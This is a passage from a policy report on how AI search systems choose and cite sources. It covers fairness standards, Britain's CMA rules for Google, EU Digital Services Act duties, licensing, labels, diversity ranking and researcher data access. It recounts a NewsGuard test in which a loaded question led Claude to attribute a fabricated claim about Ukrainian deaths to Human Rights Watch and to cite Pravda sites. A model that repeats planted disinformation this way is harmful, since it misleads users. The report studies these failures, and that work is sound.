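Sources probably influence readers more through the text of the answer than through the links, because people rarely look at the links. Li and Aral cite earlier studies in which political messages written by AI were as persuasive as those written by people, so the text alone can change minds. Miyazaki and Hall collected voting advice in Japan and traced it partly to one party's free newspaper, which suggests how sources could shape that text.

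## What would fair sourcing be, and how could it be brought about?

To show that an AI search system favors some sources, an audit must compare the system's citations with a mix of sources that the auditor considers fair. Few audits defend their choice of mix, and their standards would lead to very different answers to the same question.

Suppose a reader asks whether the government should cap rents, and the answer has room for ten links.

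| Standard | What the ten links might be | Research that comes close to assuming it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space for rival sides | Five pages for a cap and five against | Hagar scored citations as zero when left and right were equal |
| Weight by expertise or evidence | Mostly studies by housing economists | Yang counted citations of highly rated outlets |
| Representation of those affected | Tenants' unions, landlords' associations, builders, homelessness charities | African Arguments counted citations of organizations based in the country concerned |
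| Resemblance to what people already read | In Britain, about four BBC pages and several large newspapers | Carragher compared citations with news traffic |
| The public's choice | Whichever publishers the reader prefers | Yang tested which sources appeared in the answers users preferred |

Giving each side equal space conflicts most directly with following the evidence. If nine studies in ten found that rent caps reduce the number of homes to let, giving each side five links would make the two findings look equally well supported. But studies can only estimate how many homes would leave the market. They can't settle whether a sitting tenant's security is worth that loss. On that question, the tenants' union and the landlords' association have as much claim to space as an economist.

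Citing more official pages can make an answer more accurate but also reduce the range of critics it cites. The housing ministry is the best source on which tenancies a rent cap covers and when it starts, so an answer with five official links instead of two would probably get fewer of those details wrong. If the total number of links stayed the same, it would also have three fewer links to people who think the cap is a mistake or too weak.

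Representing those affected is hard because some of them have no organization. Landlords and current tenants often have one, but someone who can't find a flat next year because the owner sold it does not. An economist's study may be the only page that covers the effect on that person.

What people already read depends partly on earlier ranking decisions. Eye-tracking research in *Online news research update*, by Britain's communications regulator Ofcom, found that an article's position in a social media feed strongly affects whether people read it. If search results work the same way, a system that copies existing reading habits also copies those earlier ranking decisions.

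The public's choice can conflict with accuracy. ALIA's *Chatbots as a Source of Information?*, a guide from Luxembourg's media regulator, describes a NewsGuard test based on a fake video with the Human Rights Watch logo, which claimed that the Ukrainian army was killing up to 450 people a month who were trying to flee conscription across the Tisza river. Claude rejected the claim when asked about it neutrally. When the question treated the deaths as real and asked only for the river's name, Claude attributed the claim to Human Rights Watch and cited Pravda sites.

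It seems most reasonable to judge each part of an answer by a different standard. Official pages are suitable sources for what the law says, and research is suitable for its likely effects. On whether the cap is worthwhile, answers should include the views of the people who would gain or lose from it. An audit could apply these standards by checking the source beside each sentence, but not by scoring the whole list of links on one scale.

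### What AI companies say about their sources

AI companies give only general descriptions of how they choose sources, such as Google's "core ranking systems" and OpenAI's "multiple factors". These descriptions wouldn't help a tenants' union learn why it is missing from answers about rent. ALIA regards companies' decisions about training data, accessible sources, instructions and ranking as a form of editorial control that users mostly can't see.

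Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed rules on how Google's AI features credit publishers. According to the CMA's final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google argued that it is inherently difficult to determine which pages made a "significant contribution" to an answer, and that a rule based on that test could force it to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources. Google also objected to disclosing more about how it ensures that answers are factual, saying this would reveal sensitive information to competitors and help people trying to game its systems.

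A company's claims about its product may not match what users get. According to *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* by the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Google claims not to show AI Overviews on news or political topics. In September 2025, the group easily got them for searches about the German government, and several named Olaf Scholz as chancellor months after he had left office. By late October, AI Overviews had become less common on political topics, but the group couldn't tell whether its complaint to the German regulator was the reason. In the United States that December, Grossman and colleagues got AI Overviews for nearly all of their questions about politicians.

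### Britain's rules for Google

The CMA's June 2026 requirement lets publishers withhold a whole directory or a single page from AI Overviews and AI Mode, so a newspaper could keep its investigation into landlords out of AI answers but leave in its guide to tenants' rights. Publishers can also withhold their content from training, including fine-tuning, which adapts an already trained model to a task.

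Google can't rank a site lower in its ordinary results for using these controls, and the CMA added a clause to deter Google from retaliating in other countries. The rules cover answers shown to users in the UK, wherever the publisher is based.

Google has nine months, until early March 2027, to make all the changes. Some publishers had told the regulator that even six months was too long. Google plans to offer the controls worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026).

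The main objection to opt-outs is that publishers may not feel free to use them. Tobitt writes that Google has reportedly threatened to exclude from its pilot AI deals any publishers that opt out. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research center in Washington, also argued during the consultation that the CMA's proposals would do little to help rival search engines offer the public more choice (KGI 2026).

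The bigger limitation for whose voices people hear is that publishers can leave but have no right to be included. If the most reliable ones leave, the remaining pages will be less reliable on average, as Zhou and colleagues found for ChatGPT and Perplexity. The CMA expects that giving every publisher the same controls will reduce the risk that those who opt out lose traffic to rivals that can't. But some rivals will choose to stay in, and the biggest may gain the most.

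The requirement also says Google must take reasonable steps to credit publishers clearly and accurately and to give users a clear way to reach their pages, while taking account of user experience, "design aesthetics and source diversity". Source diversity is therefore one of several factors for Google to weigh, with no set minimum. Many publishers and other respondents wanted tougher wording, such as a duty to make attribution "prominent". The regulator instead dropped its proposed "significant contribution" test, accepting that it is technically hard to identify which pages an answer relies on.

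The CMA also rejected a complaints process for publishers whose work Google misattributes, because Google might have to handle complaints from a significant share of the billions of websites in its index. A publisher with a persistent problem can withdraw the affected pages, which leaves a small charity to choose between a misleading mention and no mention.

Nobody can yet say whether the rules work, but they should produce useful evidence. Google has to tell publishers which visits come from its AI features, so publishers can compare those readers with others. It must also publish compliance reports every six months for the first year.

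### Duties under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services pose to society, reduce those risks and submit to independent audits. Google Search was already covered. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT, whose search function had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

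The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) names harm to media pluralism as one of the risks that designated services must assess. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) concludes that OpenAI should therefore assess how ChatGPT's citations affect publishers' visibility. OpenAI's duties under the law begin in January 2027.

It is less clear which rules apply when ChatGPT answers a question about rent caps from memory, without searching, because the designation is based on the search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission has not settled this.

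The law's main weakness is that it doesn't define a pluralistic mix of sources, and the company makes the initial assessment of its own product. OpenAI could compare ChatGPT's citations with news traffic and report that ChatGPT cites the *Guardian* far too often, or compare them with a list of reliable outlets and report no problem. AlgorithmWatch also considers enforcement too weak. It says Google should have assessed the risks of AI Overviews before launching them, and that it remains unclear whether Google did.

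The Commission is also using competition law. In December 2025, it opened an investigation into how Google uses publishers' content for AI. The investigation could lead to fines of up to 10% of Google's global annual revenue. AI Overviews reached France on 22 July 2026, and in October five French groups representing publishers and digital marketers complained to the Commission. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, notes that the groups haven't published the complaint and their statement gives no traffic figures.

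The Commission has also asked publishers whether they plan to use Google's opt-out and what commercial factors would influence them, according to The News International's *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). Their replies could show whether the British remedy is worth copying, since an opt-out changes little if publishers can't afford to use it.

Another decision, which the European Commission adopted on 16 July 2026, might affect sources more directly. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings sharing Google Search data* sets out how Google must share search data with competitors, including AI chatbots that search the web. If more companies could build good indexes, a publisher that one system overlooked would have a better chance of appearing in another. But the shared data record what Google's users did with Google's results, so rivals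 that learn from the data could rank pages much as Google does.

### Payment and labels

IPPR wants the British government to make AI companies pay for the news they use, through collective licensing deals in which one body negotiates for a wide range of publishers. This would address IPPR's concern that separate deals shut out small and local outlets. IPPR has also suggested an independent taskforce to help set up the licenses.

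This is still a proposal. According to Tobitt, the CMA said in January 2026 that it would wait 12 months to see the effect of its initial measures before deciding whether to act on payment terms. In its June decision, it said only that it will bring forward further measures on a "fair exchange of value" if needed.

The obvious way to divide the money from a collective license is by number of links, but that would reward the outlets that AI systems already link to most. If ChatGPT's payments followed the links in IPPR's test, the *Guardian* would get £27 of every £100 and the *Daily Mail* nothing. Equal payments would help small publishers more but would also reward sites that publish little of value.

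Any effect of a collective deal on which sources AI search cites would probably come from access rather than payment. If a deal led the BBC to unblock ChatGPT, Britain's most-read news outlet could appear in ChatGPT's answers again.

IPPR's other idea for news is a publicly funded AI service led by the BBC. It might be reliable, but the BBC is already the top news source in AI Overviews, so the service would improve accuracy more than variety.

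IPPR also proposes standardized "nutrition labels" that show where an AI answer comes from and what shaped it. Tobitt adds that the labels should explain how the system selects its sources and give users a more active choice. The closest legal requirement in Britain is the CMA's rule that Google must publish an explanation of its approach to attribution. Two respondents wanted that explanation to cover how Google selects and ranks sources.

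A label would have to count voices rather than publishers. For the six-link rent answer described earlier, a label reading "three newspapers, one ministry, one landlords' group, one university" would be accurate but would hide that half of the voices came from the government.

The experiments on links also suggest that few people would use the label, and that it could make an answer look more trustworthy even to people who don't read the label. A test would need to include misleading labels as well as accurate ones to see whether readers notice the difference.

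### Changing what the system selects

In a March 2026 memo, FDD recommends that AI companies keep their own lists of state-aligned media, demote the listed outlets, especially when independent sources exist, and label those that still appear. The criteria for listing would be government ownership, editorial independence and the press freedom rating of the outlet's home country. FDD said no AI company had such a list at the time. It also wants US government agencies to demand that the AI companies they buy from be transparent about citations.

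Governments and researchers disagree about which outlets belong on a list of state-aligned media, especially Al Jazeera. FDD considers state alignment more straightforward to judge than bias, but wants regional experts involved because AI models judged alignment badly.

Demoting an outlet such as Turkey's Anadolu Agency could also move answers for Turkish readers further towards English-language sources, if the search finds few independent Turkish outlets. And demotion does nothing about most domestic policy questions, where the official sources are the government's own ministries.

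A more general approach is to rank for variety. A common method, maximal marginal relevance, picks pages one at a time and penalizes any page that resembles one it has already picked:

score = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest page already picked

The setting λ runs from 0 to 1 and determines how much relevance counts. Suppose λ is 0.7 and the system has already picked a newspaper's report of the housing minister's speech on rents. These invented figures show how it would choose the next page.

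| Candidate page | Relevance | Similarity to the first report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another newspaper's report of the speech | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Tenants' union briefing | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Invented story on an unknown site | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

Ranking by relevance alone would pick the other newspaper. The variety rule skips it, as intended, but ranks the invented story above the union's briefing because the story resembles no reliable page. A system would therefore need to check quality first, and that check could bring back the preference for well-known names. The method also measures differences in text, so two landlords' associations with differently written pages would count as variety.

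Hagar's test with balanced sets of articles showed that retrieving more varied pages doesn't guarantee more varied citations. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, telling models not to favor any outlet didn't work well either. Hiding the outlets' names worked better, but readers need those names in the finished answer to tell whether a claim comes from a ministry or a blog.

Simpler changes have shown clearer results. Song and colleagues' shopping test suggests that longer extracts would make models rely less on a website's name. In Bridgman and Owen's Canadian audit, models usually named their sources when asked, and companies could make that the default. Meanwhile, ALIA advises users to set custom instructions that tell a chatbot to cite its sources and present different points of view.

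The closest thing to a test of regulation is ITS Rio's comparison of AI answers to Brazilian voters before and after the electoral court's new resolution. Official sources appeared more often afterwards, but the companies may have changed their products for other reasons.

### Access for outside auditors

Outsiders can't tell from the finished answers alone whether most of these remedies work. Several respondents asked the CMA to order an independent baseline audit of Google before the rules take effect, so that later changes could be measured against it.

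European law lets researchers request companies' internal data. They apply to a national regulator, which checks the request and passes it to the company, as *Regulating pressing systemic risks* explains. Researchers must show that the data would help them study a risk the law covers. AlgorithmWatch made one of the first requests in October 2025, asking Google how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the AI Overview.

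The rules should have applied from February 2024, but researchers waited another 20 months before they could use them. AlgorithmWatch also doubts that regulators will act firmly on what researchers find.

According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the Digital Services Act also gives researchers who haven't had this vetting, including those at nonprofits, a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. This could make it easier to audit the product people use instead of the developer version.

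The most valuable internal record would list the pages that the search step returned for each policy question and the pages the answer cited. Without the list of returned pages, Mochizuki and Noguchi couldn't tell whether GPT-5 had received party websites and not cited them or had never received them. Vetted researchers will be able to request this record once OpenAI's duties begin in January 2027.
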